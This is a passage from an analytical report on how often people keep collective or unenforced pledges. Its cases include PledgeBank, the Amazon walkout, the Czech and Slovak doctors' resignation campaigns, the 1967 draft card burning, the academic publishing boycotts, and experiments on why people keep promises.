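Nearly half of the signers joined after the pledge had passed its target. They knew the event was going ahead, so their promise was in practice unconditional. Nobody has reported whether they were more or less likely to write a post than the first thousand signers. The completion rate among the first thousand could therefore be well above or below the overall rate.

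Signers could also mark the pledge as completed on PledgeBank, but few did. In Climb to the Stars' *A Week After Ada Lovelace Day (ALD09)* (2009), a blogger who had written about Marie Curie and followed the event on Twitter for most of the day says she almost forgot to mark her own pledge. A friend had a lot of trouble finding out how to do it. Any completion rate based on those marks would have been much too low.

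The pledge was easy to keep. It took an hour or two of writing, on a date that every signer knew in advance and that came only eleven weeks after the pledge opened. Signers could watch the posts appear during the day. Their effort was also unlikely to be wasted, because a post about Marie Curie does some good even if nobody else writes one, whereas a half-built dike does none. Most signers who wrote nothing probably forgot or were busy, and fear of being the only one can't have stopped many of them.

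### A library and a campaign group

Three friends from the Indian state of Orissa launched a pledge on 1 April 2006 to build a children's library there. Pratham Books' *Pioneering library sparks volunteerism* names them as Satyajit Puhan, an economist; Sujit Mahapatra, a doctoral student of English literature; and Ayushman Sarangi, a computer engineer. They wanted a thousand people to contribute and had found that many by 2007, according to the developer who had picked the First 1000 as a favourite.

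The library opened in Bhubaneswar, the state capital. Volunteers ran it, and any child could drop in and read, though at first nobody could borrow the books. According to mySociety's history, people all over the world had donated books and money, but it doesn't give the number of signers who did. The opening shows that enough donations arrived, but not how many signers kept their pledges, because some donors could have sent several parcels.

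The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain, began with a 2005 pledge to make monthly payments to such an organisation if 1,000 others would too. In its 2015 history, mySociety wrote that "over 1,000 people donated" and called this probably PledgeBank's biggest success. But in 2007 it had written on its blog only that the pledge got the group started with 1,000 supporters. The number of donors is so close to the number of signers needed that mySociety may have assumed everyone who signed paid. It was more careful about the Free State Project in the same list, writing that 1,000 people had "pledged" to move.

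Enough signers paid to keep the group going. Two years after the pledge, its observers were watching electronic voting trials, and Martin Keegan commented on Irving's post in 2012 that it had "got off the ground financially, unlike previous such groups". A monthly payment is a more demanding test than a single donation because the donor can cancel it at any time, but most people who set one up don't reconsider it each month.

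### Why PledgeBank faded

mySociety stopped accepting new pledges in February 2015 and let people sign existing ones until the end of June. mySociety's *Goodbye to some old friends* (2015) says that it had won new funding for its main sites and could no longer spare time for the others. Pledges that were still short of their targets at the end of June were never tested.

Irving had called the site a failure three years earlier. He compared it with Kickstarter and with Groupon, which sold discount vouchers that became valid if enough people bought them. Groupon's founder, Andrew Mason, had started with a site called The Point, which organised consumer boycotts using much the same method as PledgeBank. The Point once tried to buy PledgeBank, but Irving says the team was "too hippy to accept". Mason then tried discounts as a side experiment, and Groupon grew to be worth $13 billion, by Irving's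 figure.

Irving's first explanation was that mySociety gave up on PledgeBank after experimenting with it for about two years, and turned to projects that did more good for the effort. PledgeBank had also refused to handle money, even though some of its most successful pledges were about money. Another mistake was expecting the site to run itself. Groupon paid people to write its offers, while people who created pledges on PledgeBank had to write and publicise them themselves.

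He also thought the team had overestimated altruism by assuming that people would join in for the sake of what they could achieve together. Kickstarter offered backers individual rewards as well. Irving's example is a documentary whose backers could receive anything from a DVD to a year's supply of fair trade bananas. One of Kickstarter's founders told him that they had planned rewards from the start, to avoid tiring donors out.

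Keegan's last main point was that PledgeBank was too broad. People were baffled when he tried to explain what it was for. He thought mySociety should have banned pledges that didn't solve a coordination problem, where people hold back only because they don't know whether others will act. A commenter called sil agreed that the site was too broad, and said he rarely thought of using it because it could be used for almost anything. Another commenter, datokrat, defended the site's breadth. He thought the problem was that it had too few users, so good ideas, such as selling one's car to slow climate change, never found enough signers.

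Several readers didn't accept that PledgeBank had failed. AnnaPS wrote that most of Irving's reasons amounted to not having run it as a commercial company, which nobody at mySociety had wanted to do. She thought he should ask whether anyone had made a better non-profit version, and she believed PledgeBank had largely succeeded by that test. Irving replied to similar comments that the site had less impact than it could have had, and that it was better to admit this and learn from it.

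Somerville, writing twelve years later, agrees with parts of both views. He too says the idea was too diffuse and gave people no reason to "Do a Thing", and that pledges with lasting effects tended to be ones where people got something out of them. Like AnnaPS, he knows of no other successful site for social causes on the same model, and he says mySociety was never going to drop everything to make PledgeBank profitable. He also blames weak marketing. Irving doubted that explanation, at least for the United States, because a funder had paid for someone to promote the site there for a year. Dixon suggests in *What does ‘failure’ mean in civic tech?* that the site may have been ahead of its time. Irving had rejected that explanation because Groupon began while PledgeBank was still going strong.

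Almost all of this is about why PledgeBank didn't attract more people. Pete's remark about trust comes closest to saying that signers broke their promises, but no commenter on either post, including Pete, complains of being let down by signers. This is weak evidence that signers kept their promises, because disappointed creators had little reason to read a developer's blog in 2012.

### Was getting people to act the hard part?

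Some commenters thought PledgeBank's real difficulty was that it asked people to do things. Sil pointed out that a Kickstarter backer hands over money and gets a CD, while a PledgeBank signer has to write to her member of parliament and may get nothing for it. Another commenter said that people with jobs and children are too busy. Irving agreed that "expecting people to do things was always going to be a struggle". He said money was the obvious solution, though he hoped it wasn't the only one.

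The claim could mean that people are reluctant to sign up for action, and mySociety's list of successes somewhat supports this. PledgeBank's founders had wanted to get people to act together, but seven of the nine larger pledges in mySociety's 2015 history collected money or goods. Only Ada Lovelace Day and the Free State Project asked signers to do something themselves. However, whoever compiled the list chose pledges for their appeal, and the first-year statistics don't separate the two kinds of pledge.

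It could also mean that people sign and then fail to act. The table below gives the evidence on that and includes the Free State Project's main pledge for comparison.

| Pledge | What signers promised | Time allowed | What is known about completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money pledges, first year | Cash | Varied | Creators received 70–80% of the money they expected, on average |
| Ada Lovelace Day | A blog post | Eleven weeks at most | Roughly half of signers |
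| First 1000 | Moving house | Two years | At most 45% of signers |
| Free State Project, main pledge | Moving house | Five years after a wait of up to fourteen | 6–24% of those who had not yet moved |

Pledges of money were kept at a higher rate, as Irving would have expected. The gap with Ada Lovelace Day may be smaller than it looks, because one figure is a share of cash and the other a share of people, and both are rough.

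Moving to another state is much harder than writing a blog post, but the share of signers who kept their pledge was perhaps only ten percentage points lower for the First 1000 than for Ada Lovelace Day. The difficulty seems to have put people off signing. Charman-Anderson found nearly 2,000 signers in eleven weeks, while the Free State Project needed almost a year to find 1,000. Those who did sign up to move had presumably thought hard about whether they could.

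Signers of both the First 1000 pledge and the main Free State pledge promised to move, but a far smaller share of those who signed the main pledge did so. The main pledge's remaining signers were less keen and had signed without knowing when they would have to move.

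## What happened when people pledged to risk their jobs or their liberty together?

Moving to New Hampshire was expensive, but Free Staters did not risk being fired or jailed for it. Amazon employees, Czech and Slovak hospital doctors and American students have all made joint pledges that put their jobs or their freedom at risk. The best evidence on whether people follow through on such pledges comes from Slovakia in 2011. About 3,800 doctors there said they were willing to resign, 2,411 gave notice, and between 1,200 and 1,600 left when the notices took effect, although the government had threatened some of them with prison.

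The other cases are harder to interpret. The Czech doctors, and the Slovak doctors who tried again in 2024, won a settlement before they had to leave their jobs. The students never reached their threshold. Amazon's employees reached theirs, but the company and the organisers disagree about how many turned up.

### A lunch hour at Amazon

In May 2023 two groups of Amazon office workers called a walkout for noon on the 31st. They wanted more freedom to work from home and faster cuts in the company's carbon emissions. The organisers said in an internal pledge that they would go ahead only if at least 1,000 workers agreed to take part, according to a CNN report carried by WRAL TechWire.

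They found twice as many. The sign-up page, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Walk out to say enough is enough*, announced that the walkout was on and listed 2,153 pledges worldwide, including 1,002 from Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

Amazon put the turnout at 300, according to *Nearly 2,000 Amazon workers to walk out after return to office* (Zahn, ABC News, 2023). Organisers estimated over 1,000 in Seattle, according to *Amazon employees stage walkout over remote work flexibility and carbon emissions* (Tech Newsday, 2023). Fortune (2023) described the crowd as "a few hundred" employees, and the local public radio station, KUOW, reported "hundreds" in *Hundreds of Amazon employees walk out over company's carbon footprint*.

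The completion rate in Seattle was therefore between 30 and 100 per cent. It could be near 100 per cent only if almost every signer came and almost nobody else did. But Fortune's photo caption mentions supporters as well as employees, and one of the campaigners KUOW quoted had already left Amazon. If the reporters' "a few hundred" means 300 to 500 people, and all of them had signed, the rate was 30 to 50 per cent. That range seems more likely, because the reporters had no side in the dispute, though crowd sizes are easy to misjudge.

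Outside Seattle, the organisers let people take part online. Workers World's *Seattle Amazon workers walk out* (2023), a sympathetic account in a socialist newspaper, reports that another 1,000 workers posted pictures of themselves with protest signs on the chat service Slack. Counting them would give a worldwide rate of about 93 per cent, but posting a picture is much easier than walking out in front of one's manager. Amazon's figure of 300 would be 14 per cent of all the pledges.

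The signers' pledge was triggered and partly kept, but it was a mild test of their commitment. The organisers had picked an hour when many people take lunch anyway. They told signers that the law protected them and that thousands of tech workers had joined walkouts without suffering for it. Employees still had some reason to be nervous, because Amazon was laying off about 27,000 people. One worker who talked to CNN asked not to be named.

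The promise was also loose. To reassure people who wanted details before committing, the organisers wrote that pledging "just shows your support". A signer who stayed at her desk over lunch could tell herself that she had already given her support. The organisers say that more than 30,000 employees had signed their earlier petitions, so asking people to leave work for an hour had cut their following by more than nine tenths before the day arrived.

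### Czech doctors threaten to emigrate

The Czech doctors promised to give up much more. In March 2010 their union asked hospital doctors to be ready to quit by the end of the year and look for work abroad unless the government improved the health system, according to Eurofound's *Hospital doctors’ resignation campaign* (2011). The campaign, called "Thank you, we're leaving", was a threat pledge, since the doctors would stay if the government met their demands.

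Radio Prague International's *Thousands of doctors promise to leave hospitals if pay is not increased* reported that more than 3,000 doctors had signed a petition saying they would resign, including as many as 80 per cent of the doctors in some hospitals. They wanted hospital doctors to earn between one and a half and three times the average wage. The union doesn't seem to have set a minimum number of signers for the resignations to go ahead. Engel, who led the union, and Kubek, who led the Czech Medical Chamber, told the health minister in a letter that doctors had decided to give notice together by 31 December.

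By 20 December, 3,513 doctors at 78 hospitals had done so. The total eventually reached 3,800 of the roughly 15,000 to 18,000 doctors in Czech hospitals, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Czech health care crisis over, doctors promised EUR80mil* (2011). It is unclear whether the union collected the letters first or doctors handed in their own.

Leoš Heger, the health minister, said that doctors would not simply leave, and that any who did would come back. Miroslav Zámečník, an adviser to the government, expected at most a few hundred to go. In February 2011, before most of the notices had run out, Heger nevertheless agreed to find two billion crowns (about €80 million) for pay. In return, the doctors had to start withdrawing their resignations three days after the two sides signed. Zámečník's forecast was never tested, because the settlement meant the doctors no longer had to carry out their threat.

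A newspaper article from the last week of 2010 shows why it could have been right. *Výpověď podepsali i lékaři, kteří jinou práci neshánějí* ("Even doctors who aren't looking for other work have signed their notice"; Syslová, 2010) describes some signers who planned to leave and others who hoped to stay. Kateřina Oborská, an anaesthetist in Brno, planned to be working in Britain by March. She had wanted to go abroad since medical school, and the campaign prompted her to do it. Others intended to withdraw their notice if they could, because they had families at home or worried about making a mistake with a patient in a foreign language. The total of 3,800 included both groups.

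### Slovakia, where the threat was carried out

The Slovak doctors' union, LOZ, copied the Czech campaign later in 2011. By late August, 3,827 doctors, well over half of those in the country's hospitals, had answered its initial call to declare that they were willing to resign. Marián Kollár, the head of LOZ, believed that all of them would sign a resignation notice, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Physicians threaten mass resignations*.

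*Doctors are ready to resign* (Liptáková, 2011) reported that 2,411 doctors gave notice on 29 September. If all of them had signed the earlier declaration, 63 per cent of those who had said they were willing to resign took the first formal step.

LOZ doesn't seem to have announced a numerical threshold either, but it held the doctors' completed resignation notices so that it could file them all at once, as Vilikovská (2011) explained in *Almost 1,500 doctors complete resignation notices* while the collection was under way. Kollár carried more than 600 notices into the head office of the University Hospital in Bratislava, according to Eurofound's *Doctors end strike alert in protracted hospital crisis* (2012). Filing the notices together gave the doctors some of the protection of a threshold, because no doctor had to be the only one in her hospital to resign.

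It also meant that a doctor who wanted to back out had to act. Her notice was already with the hospital, so she would lose her job unless she withdrew it, whereas someone who had pledged to move to New Hampshire could break the promise by doing nothing. Kickstarter collects money in a similar way, except that the doctors had two months to change their minds.

The Slovak government offered doctors an extra €300 a month, less than half of the €700 their union wanted, according to the Associated Press (2011). By 29 November, two days before the deadline, about 400 doctors had withdrawn their resignation notices, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia declares state of emergency at 15 state-run hospitals* (2011). The state of emergency began that day and allowed the authorities to order doctors at the 15 hospitals to keep working. Anyone who refused risked a fine or prison.

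The last two days were the hardest for the union. Of the doctors at the fifteen worst-affected hospitals, only those in Košice had withdrawn their resignations by the end of the 29th, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Košice hospital doctors withdraw their resignations* (2011). On the 30th the union was urging doctors to stay united, while the health ministry said that many were signing new terms, according to Terenzani's *Many protesting doctors do not come to work* (2011).

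According to a later article, *Doctors return to hospitals* (Terenzani, 2011), the resignations of just over 1,200 doctors took effect on 1 December. EUobserver puts the number higher, at about 1,600 medical staff, and says three quarters of them agreed to go back after the settlement. Three quarters of 1,600 is 1,200, so one of the two reporters may have confused the number who left with the number who agreed to return.

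Between 50 and 66 per cent of the doctors who had given notice therefore left, or between 31 and 42 per cent of the 3,827 who had declared themselves willing. The government had not yet met the union's demands, so those who stayed had defected, although some may have thought €300 a month was a fair offer.

Many of the doctors ordered back to work under the emergency order said they were ill and stayed at home, and the Czech government lent Slovakia 25 military doctors to help fill the gaps. Early on 3 December, the Slovak government gave in. It promised to raise doctors' pay in stages to between 1.25 and 2.3 times the average wage, and to let everyone who had left return to the same post.

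Most of the doctors did not accept right away. LOZ told them to wait for its coordinators instead of taking contracts directly from hospital directors, so that no hospital could shut anyone out, and the return took another four days. Several dozen doctors chose not to come back. The rest had kept their pledge for two days when the settlement released them, so nobody knows how many would have held out for two months.

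The pay rise went to every doctor, including those who had withdrawn their notices or never given any, so doctors could have benefited without leaving. At least 1,200 left anyway, even though they could be prosecuted for it under the order.

### The 2024 campaign

LOZ used the method again thirteen years later, saying that the government had not carried out a 2022 agreement. The news agency TASR reported that 2,462 doctors had notices ready to file on 22 October (*Hospital Doctors Ready to File Notices En Masse by End of Month*, 2024). A week later, it reported that the union had again delivered notices in bulk, including 511 at the University Hospital in Bratislava.

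This time the number of notices grew after filing began, to more than 3,200 by 4 November and eventually more than 3,300. The government signed an agreement on 20 December. TASR's *Doctors across Slovakia Withdraw Resignation Notices* reports that doctors all over the country withdrew their notices on New Year's Eve. As with the Czech pledge, they were released from their promise to leave. LOZ called the return conditional and gave the government until the end of February to keep its side of the agreement.

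| Campaign | Promised or prepared to resign | Gave notice | Withdrew before a settlement | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, 2010–11 | More than 3,000 | 3,800 | Not known | Untested, because a settlement came first |
| Slovak, 2011 | 3,827 | 2,411 | 800–1,200 | 1,200–1,600 |
| Slovak, 2024 | 2,462 by 22 October | More than 3,300 | Not known | Untested, because a settlement came first |

### Why a settlement hides the number who would have gone

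About 2,000 Slovak doctors still had resignation notices in place on 29 November 2011, but somewhere between 400 and 800 of them dropped out over the next two days. If the government had met the doctors' demands on the 29th, the union could have claimed, wrongly, that all 2,000 had been ready to leave.

The Czech government settled before its doctors reached the equivalent point. If they had dropped out at the Slovak rate, about 1,900 to 2,500 of the 3,800 would have left. That is only an illustration. More might have left because nobody had threatened them with prison, or fewer because their campaign also asked them to look for work abroad.

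A minister may give in without believing that most of the signers mean it, because a hospital that loses even a third of its anaesthetists has to cancel operations. Heger said in public that the doctors would stay, but he still paid. The settlement shows that he thought the threat too dangerous to ignore, but not whether he expected 3,000 departures or 500. Governments are also more likely to settle with the most determined unions, so the campaigns that end in a settlement may include those whose signers were most likely to leave.

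Doctors' return to work doesn't show whether they had been bluffing, because under the Czech agreement they were all supposed to withdraw their notices. Only people who leave even after a settlement reveal their intentions. At Penta Hospitals, a private Slovak chain, seven of the 42 doctors who gave notice in 2024 did not withdraw it. At Agel, another private chain, all the doctors who gave notice withdrew it. The seven at Penta may, like Oborská, have wanted to leave anyway, in which case their decisions are weak evidence of how many doctors would have left for the sake of the campaign. It is equally hard to judge whether the OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023 would have done so.

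Czech doctors did later carry out a less risky threat. In December 2023, 6,000 of them refused to sign overtime contracts, and hospitals went into crisis mode until the government agreed to raise pay, according to Radio Prague International's *Health minister and doctors unions sign agreement ending partial strike in hospitals*. These doctors kept their jobs throughout, so their refusal shows that doctors will act together against the government, but not that they will give up their jobs together.

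### Five hundred draft cards

In 1967 the United States was conscripting men for the war in Vietnam. Students could defer service, but every man of draft age had to have a draft card, and destroying one was a crime. Bruce Dancis, a student at Cornell University, tore his up in December 1966. He faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and none of the twenty or so others in the university's draft-resistance group was ready to destroy their own cards, he recalls in *Home Front* (Roberts and Dancis).

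In early March people from the group asked for 500 men to burn their cards together at a peace march in New York on 15 April. The social critic Paul Goodman described the plan in The New York Review of Books, without naming the university. The pledge would be binding only if 500 men signed it. About a dozen of the students meant to burn their cards whatever happened. Goodman called himself a partisan of the students, and his son belonged to the Cornell group.

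The students got far fewer than 500 pledges. Many other radicals thought it foolish to give up a safe deferment while the movement was so weak. The committee running the march didn't want the burning either, because unions and other moderate allies were threatening to pull out. The students gathered pledges fastest when someone tried to stop them. After Cornell's student government banned the collection, they gathered fifty pledges in one week.

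Goodman doesn't say how many men pledged in all. He reports that the students met the night before the march to find out who would still burn his card, now that nobody was bound to, and that 57 would. *Spring 1967*, a history of Students for a Democratic Society, the radical group many of the organisers belonged to, puts the number at fifty or sixty. It also reports that 391 people at Cornell signed statements that spring refusing to fight in Vietnam. Signing carried some risk, but much less than burning a card in front of federal agents.

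The next morning, people burned about three times as many cards as the meeting had led anyone to expect. A friend of one of the students counted 158 burners, and the students accepted that figure. Goodman gives the FBI's estimate as 175 to 185, and Dancis put it at about 185 in Fifth Estate's interview *Draft Card Burning to Stop Vietnam War* (2017). Two New York newspapers reported only a few dozen. Some of the burners were women burning the cards of absent husbands or friends, so not all of the 158 would have been risking prison for a card of their own.

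This did not test the conditional pledge, and a man who burned his card went further than he had promised. Dividing the 158 people who burned cards by the 57 who had committed themselves the night before would give an absurd completion rate of 277 per cent, because the 158 included people who had never signed up. Turnout can depend heavily on such people.

### What the 57 made possible

For the dozen who had decided to go ahead in any case, the threshold was a way to recruit others. Missing it meant fewer people joined them, but they lost little else. A threshold can also do harm here, because everyone can see exactly how far short the organisers have fallen. The 57 knew they were far short of the 500 they had asked for, but they went ahead. Goodman thought they kept going mostly out of despair about the war.

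Roughly a hundred others joined them on the day. According to *Spring 1967*, twenty cards were burning, then fifty, and then men began pushing in from the edge of the crowd with theirs. Each person who acted seems to have made it easier for the next. Those men had had six weeks to sign the pledge, but they may have found it more convincing to see fifty people commit a crime in front of them than to hear that people had signed a form.

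Less dramatic explanations are possible. Some of the hundred may have decided weeks earlier and missed the meeting, since people had come from colleges in other parts of the country. Burning a card is also unusually easy to do on impulse. The men had their cards with them, someone had brought a fire in a coffee can, and burning a card took seconds. Resigning takes longer, so a doctor who admires her colleagues for doing it has time to think about her mortgage before she writes her own letter.

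The first to act also ran the greatest risk. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, one of the burners reported that the FBI had visited most of them, but that only Gary Rader, an army reservist who had burned his card in uniform, had been charged so far. Dancis, who had started the protest, went to prison for nineteen months for the card he had torn up on his own. He said that the government had cleverly singled out ringleaders like him, and that 90 per cent of people who broke the draft law were never prosecuted. Joining the crowd protected the others fairly well, even though there were fewer than 200 of them.

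Six months later, on 16 October 1967, nearly 1,500 men in eighteen cities took part in a coordinated return of draft cards, according to the Library of America (2016). A separate group on the West Coast had called for this protest on the day of the Central Park burning, before it could have known how many cards would be burned. The students in Central Park had still shown that such a protest was possible, and their example may have persuaded some of the men who took part in October.

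## How often do people keep promises that nobody enforces?

In the few cases where someone has checked, between half and three quarters of people kept a promise that nobody could enforce. Most of those promises were easy to keep, and hardly any depended on what other people did. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence on how people act when their choice does depend on others. In one of them, about half the participants were willing to contribute to a common pool if others did, and nearly a third gave nothing no matter how much the others gave.

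### The boycott of Elsevier

In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised Elsevier, a large publisher of scientific journals, in a blog post. A petition called the Cost of Knowledge followed, against the company's prices and its practice of selling journals in bundles. Nearly 16,000 researchers signed it, and more than 80 per cent of them promised not to publish in Elsevier's journals. The promise had no threshold, so it applied as soon as they signed.

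Four years later, three psychologists at the University of Leuven looked up what the signers in chemistry and psychology, about 500 in each field, had published since (Heyman, Moors and Storms, 2016, *On the Cost of Knowledge*). They compiled publication lists from Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources, and used the date a journal received each paper to tell whether its author had already signed.

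| What signers had done since signing | Share |
|---|---|
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published nothing, as far as anyone could tell | 19% |
| Could not be identified | 21% |

Excluding the last two groups, 23 of the 60 signers who published anything (38 per cent) had broken their promise. Signers who published nothing technically kept a promise not to publish with Elsevier. If they are counted, between 56 and 77 per cent of all signers kept their promise, depending on what the unidentified signers did.

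Many of those who broke the promise may have had little choice. A paper can have a dozen authors, and usually the first or last of them decides where to send it. Among the signers who appeared in Elsevier journals, 65 per cent in chemistry and 46 per cent in psychology were not the first, last or sole author. If those percentages hold for people as well as papers, only about one signer in ten published with Elsevier as first, last or sole author. A signer who didn't choose the journal could still have taken her name off the paper, but she would have lost credit for her work. Other signers may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal, since titles such as *Cell* began with an independent publisher.

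Other gaps in the data make the signers look better at keeping their promise than they were. Heyman and colleagues could not see papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still reviewing. When the dates were unclear, they gave signers the benefit of the doubt, even where it was "fairly obvious" that the promise had been broken. They also covered four years at most, and each further year gives people more chances to break a promise with no end date.

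The study had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't signed, so it can't show how much the promise changed anyone's behaviour. Suppose a fifth of the papers in a field appear in Elsevier journals. A signer who has forgotten the petition and publishes five papers has a 67 per cent chance of publishing at least one of them there. With two papers, her chance is 36 per cent. So the 38 per cent figure could reflect real restraint if signers typically published five papers, or hardly any if they typically published two.

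A boycott also differs from a promise to move house because people keep it by not doing something. This takes no effort until the signer has a paper that belongs in an Elsevier journal. Then she has to refuse to submit it there, perhaps against the wishes of her co-authors. Heyman and colleagues describe the temptation to break the pledge as a social dilemma, in which a signer does best if she keeps publishing in prestigious Elsevier journals while everyone else's boycott forces the company to change.

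In 2015 the whole editorial board of the Elsevier journal *Lingua* went much further than the petition asked by resigning and starting a rival, *Glossa*. The members of this small group knew one another and, unlike the 16,000 people who signed the petition online, could see whether everyone had followed through.

### A boycott with nowhere to publish

An earlier petition, organised by a group calling itself the Public Library of Science (PLOS), had asked for more. Its signers pledged that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only those journals that made their research papers free online within six months. PLOS's *Early History* gives this wording and says that nearly 34,000 scientists eventually signed. The pledge had a start date but no threshold, and in this report's terms it was a threat, because journals could avoid the boycott by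 changing their policies.

Most of them didn't. On 31 August, the day before the boycott was due to start, the ten organisers wrote to more than 26,000 signers (Public Library of Science, 2001). They named several journals that had agreed, including the *British Medical Journal* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but admitted that there were too few to take all the papers the signers needed to publish. They asked signers to make every effort to use the journals that had agreed and, where that wasn't feasible, to choose the journal that came closest. Knight (2001) reported that the boycott could not yet take full effect.

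After that letter, it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking the pledge. Anyone who sent a paper to a journal that charged readers could say they had tried to avoid it. Most publishers hadn't met the demand, but the organisers had excused signers from a promise that many could keep only by ceasing to publish. People kept signing, and Hagan (2001), in *PLoS plans to publish its own journals*, counted 27,095 signatures on 5 September and another 110 by the next day.

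Nobody seems to have checked where these signers published. Downes, a blogger, passed on a press report that the boycott had produced little change in behaviour, and PLOS says that publishing remained "largely unchanged" until it started its own journals in 2003. PLOS's statement is about the whole industry, and it would be true even if a few thousand signers had kept their word.

### Researchers who wait for one another

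Neither boycott was a conditional pledge, but Free Our Knowledge, a website for researchers, was set up to run such pledges. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone can propose a campaign of the form "we will all do X when Y people have pledged". Signers stay anonymous until the threshold is reached, which protects a junior researcher from seeming eccentric or uncompetitive. The site then publishes the names, tells everyone to begin, and later marks each pledge as completed or broken. Signers whose circumstances change can withdraw before the threshold is reached, so the list should contain fewer people who have lost interest than the Free State Project's did.

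This would produce the completion rates that PledgeBank never published. However, no conditional campaign on the site seems to have reached its threshold.

The easiest pledge came fairly close to its threshold. Signers promised to preregister one study within two years, which means recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting or analysing the data. The pledge would take effect once 100 people in the same field had signed, according to the Center for Open Science's *Take the Preregistration Pledge with Project Free Our Knowledge*. By September 2021 it had stalled at around 70 signers in psychology and fewer in other fields. In the discussion of Free Our Knowledge's *Preregistration Pledge* (2020), one signer wrote that he already preregistered everything. An organiser then wondered whether the threshold was needed and considered asking signers if they would go ahead without it.

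A later campaign asked for a bigger sacrifice. Researchers in the cognitive sciences promised to publish one paper in a "diamond" journal, which charges neither readers nor authors, within five years of the 500th signature. Such journals tend to have less prestige, so the paper might count for less when its author applied for a job. Mihaela Cimpian, one of the campaign's founders, said in an interview that 138 people had signed by June 2024 (Trentacosti, 2024, *Pledging to sustainable open access in the field of cognitive sciences*). She said signers who broke the pledge would face "no personal consequences", although their names would be public by then. An undated openaccess.nl page, *Collective Action In Science Diamond*, describes the threshold as not yet reached.

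The organisers' expectations were modest. Laurens Kemp applied unsuccessfully for $10,000 to promote the campaign. He put its chance of reaching 500 signatures within a year at 80 per cent with the money and about 50 per cent without it. When a commenter asked how to measure success, Kemp replied in *Free Our Knowledge* that it would be "a great milestone" if 20 per cent of signers had a paper accepted after one year. Academic publishing is slow, and signers would have had another four years, so this isn't a forecast of the final rate. But it is one of the few cases where an organiser said beforehand what share of signers he hoped would act early.

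### Giving ten per cent

The charity Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10 per cent of their income to effective charities for life. The pledge doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and most people who take it do so because they already believe in giving.

In 2014 the organisation estimated that about 6 per cent of its members left or stopped replying each year. Later surveys of the effective altruism movement, which many members belong to, suggested that far more were not keeping the pledge. Among self-reported members, excluding students and those who earned $10,000 or less, 62 per cent reported giving a tenth of their income in 2015 and 52 per cent in 2017. Some people save up two years' donations and give them together, but averaging 2015 and 2016 raised the share only to 69 per cent. About 40 per cent of members reported donations that didn't match the pledge in a given year.

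These figures are self-reported, and the true rate could easily be lower, since people who have drifted away from the movement are unlikely to fill in its survey. Some apparent defaulters may have taken only a smaller trial pledge and called themselves members, but 81 per cent of those whose names could be looked up were on the membership roll, so this explains only a few of the cases.

Members who earned more than $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than those who earned less than $30,000. Members who gave less than the pledged tenth of their income still gave 4.5 per cent on average, compared with 2.4 per cent among non-members who gave less than a tenth. A partial donation is still useful to a charity, but a promise to move to New Hampshire can only be counted as kept or not kept.

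### Does it help to make the promise public?

An audit can't show whether people acted because they had promised, since people who promise would often have acted anyway. For instance, people who promised to pay their taxes on time in return for a lottery entry already had better records of paying on time than those who didn't promise. Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomised trial, in which they ask randomly chosen people to promise and compare them with people they didn't ask.

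*Pledge campaigns to encourage charitable giving*, by Cotterill, John and Richardson, describes a campaign involving 11,812 households in two electoral wards of Manchester. Every household received a letter saying that in a few weeks a charity would ask for a children's book for school libraries in South Africa. The researchers varied the wording at random. Some letters asked people to pledge a book in advance, and some also promised local publicity for those who gave. No household's pledge depended on whether its neighbours pledged.

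*The Impact of a Pledge Request and the Promise of Publicity* (2013) reports a trial that asked households by letter to pledge a book. The pledge request alone made no statistically significant difference to how many gave one. Adding a promise of publicity raised the share from 7.3 to 8.9 per cent, though publicity without the pledge might have worked as well. The trial counted every household that was asked, including those that threw the letter away, so it doesn't show what share of pledgers donated.

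Promises to vote have a somewhat larger effect. For *Walking the Walk?* (2018), Mia Costa, Brian Schaffner and Alicia Prevost worked with an environmental group before the 2016 American election, randomly assigning young people either to a pledge to vote or to the usual reminders. The pledge raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points, and by 5.6 points among people who had never voted. This promise was also unconditional. Voting takes an hour or so on a date that everyone knows, and many of these people would have voted anyway.

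People seem to keep public promises more often. In a campaign for gender equity at an American medical centre, more than 80 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept their pledge, and the rate was higher among people who had let the organisers publish theirs. *Lessons and Future Directions for a Gender Equity Pledge Campaign* leaves open whether publicity caused the difference. People who were more confident of keeping their pledge may have been more willing to have it published. Those who had done nothing may also have been less likely to answer the survey.

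People who sign a public pledge have little to fear from having their names published if they expect nobody to check whether they kept it. The names of the Elsevier boycotters were online from the start, but three psychologists had to do a good deal of searching to find out who had broken the promise.

### Why anyone keeps a promise

If nobody is watching and there is no penalty, a selfish person would break any promise they would be better off breaking. Economists have tested whether people do this by giving them money and letting them talk.

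In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired students who never learned each other's identity. The first student could end the game, leaving both with $5, or trust her partner. If she trusted him, he could either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave her $12 unless it came up one. Since rolling a one also left her with nothing, a student who got nothing couldn't be sure that her partner had cheated her.

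Without any communication, 20 of 45 partners chose to roll. When partners could first send a written message, which many used to promise that they would roll, 28 of 42 did. The opportunity to make a promise therefore raised cooperation from 44 to 67 per cent, even though breaking one would have earned the partner an extra $4 without reproach. Each promise was made by one person to another and involved no threshold.

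Charness and Dufwenberg thought that promises work because they lead the other person to expect something, and people feel guilty about letting others down. Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) compares this explanation with another, that people might simply dislike breaking their word. To tell the two apart, Vanberg gave some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The player who had to decide knew about the switch and could see what somebody else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so their expectations stayed the same.

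Nearly three quarters of players kept a promise they had made to their partner, but only a little over half were as generous to a new partner who had received a promise from another player. Guilt about disappointing the partner's hopes therefore can't fully explain why people keep promises, since it should have had the same effect in both cases. In *Promises and Expectations*, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) later found that people were also more likely to keep their own promise when they believed the other person was counting on it.

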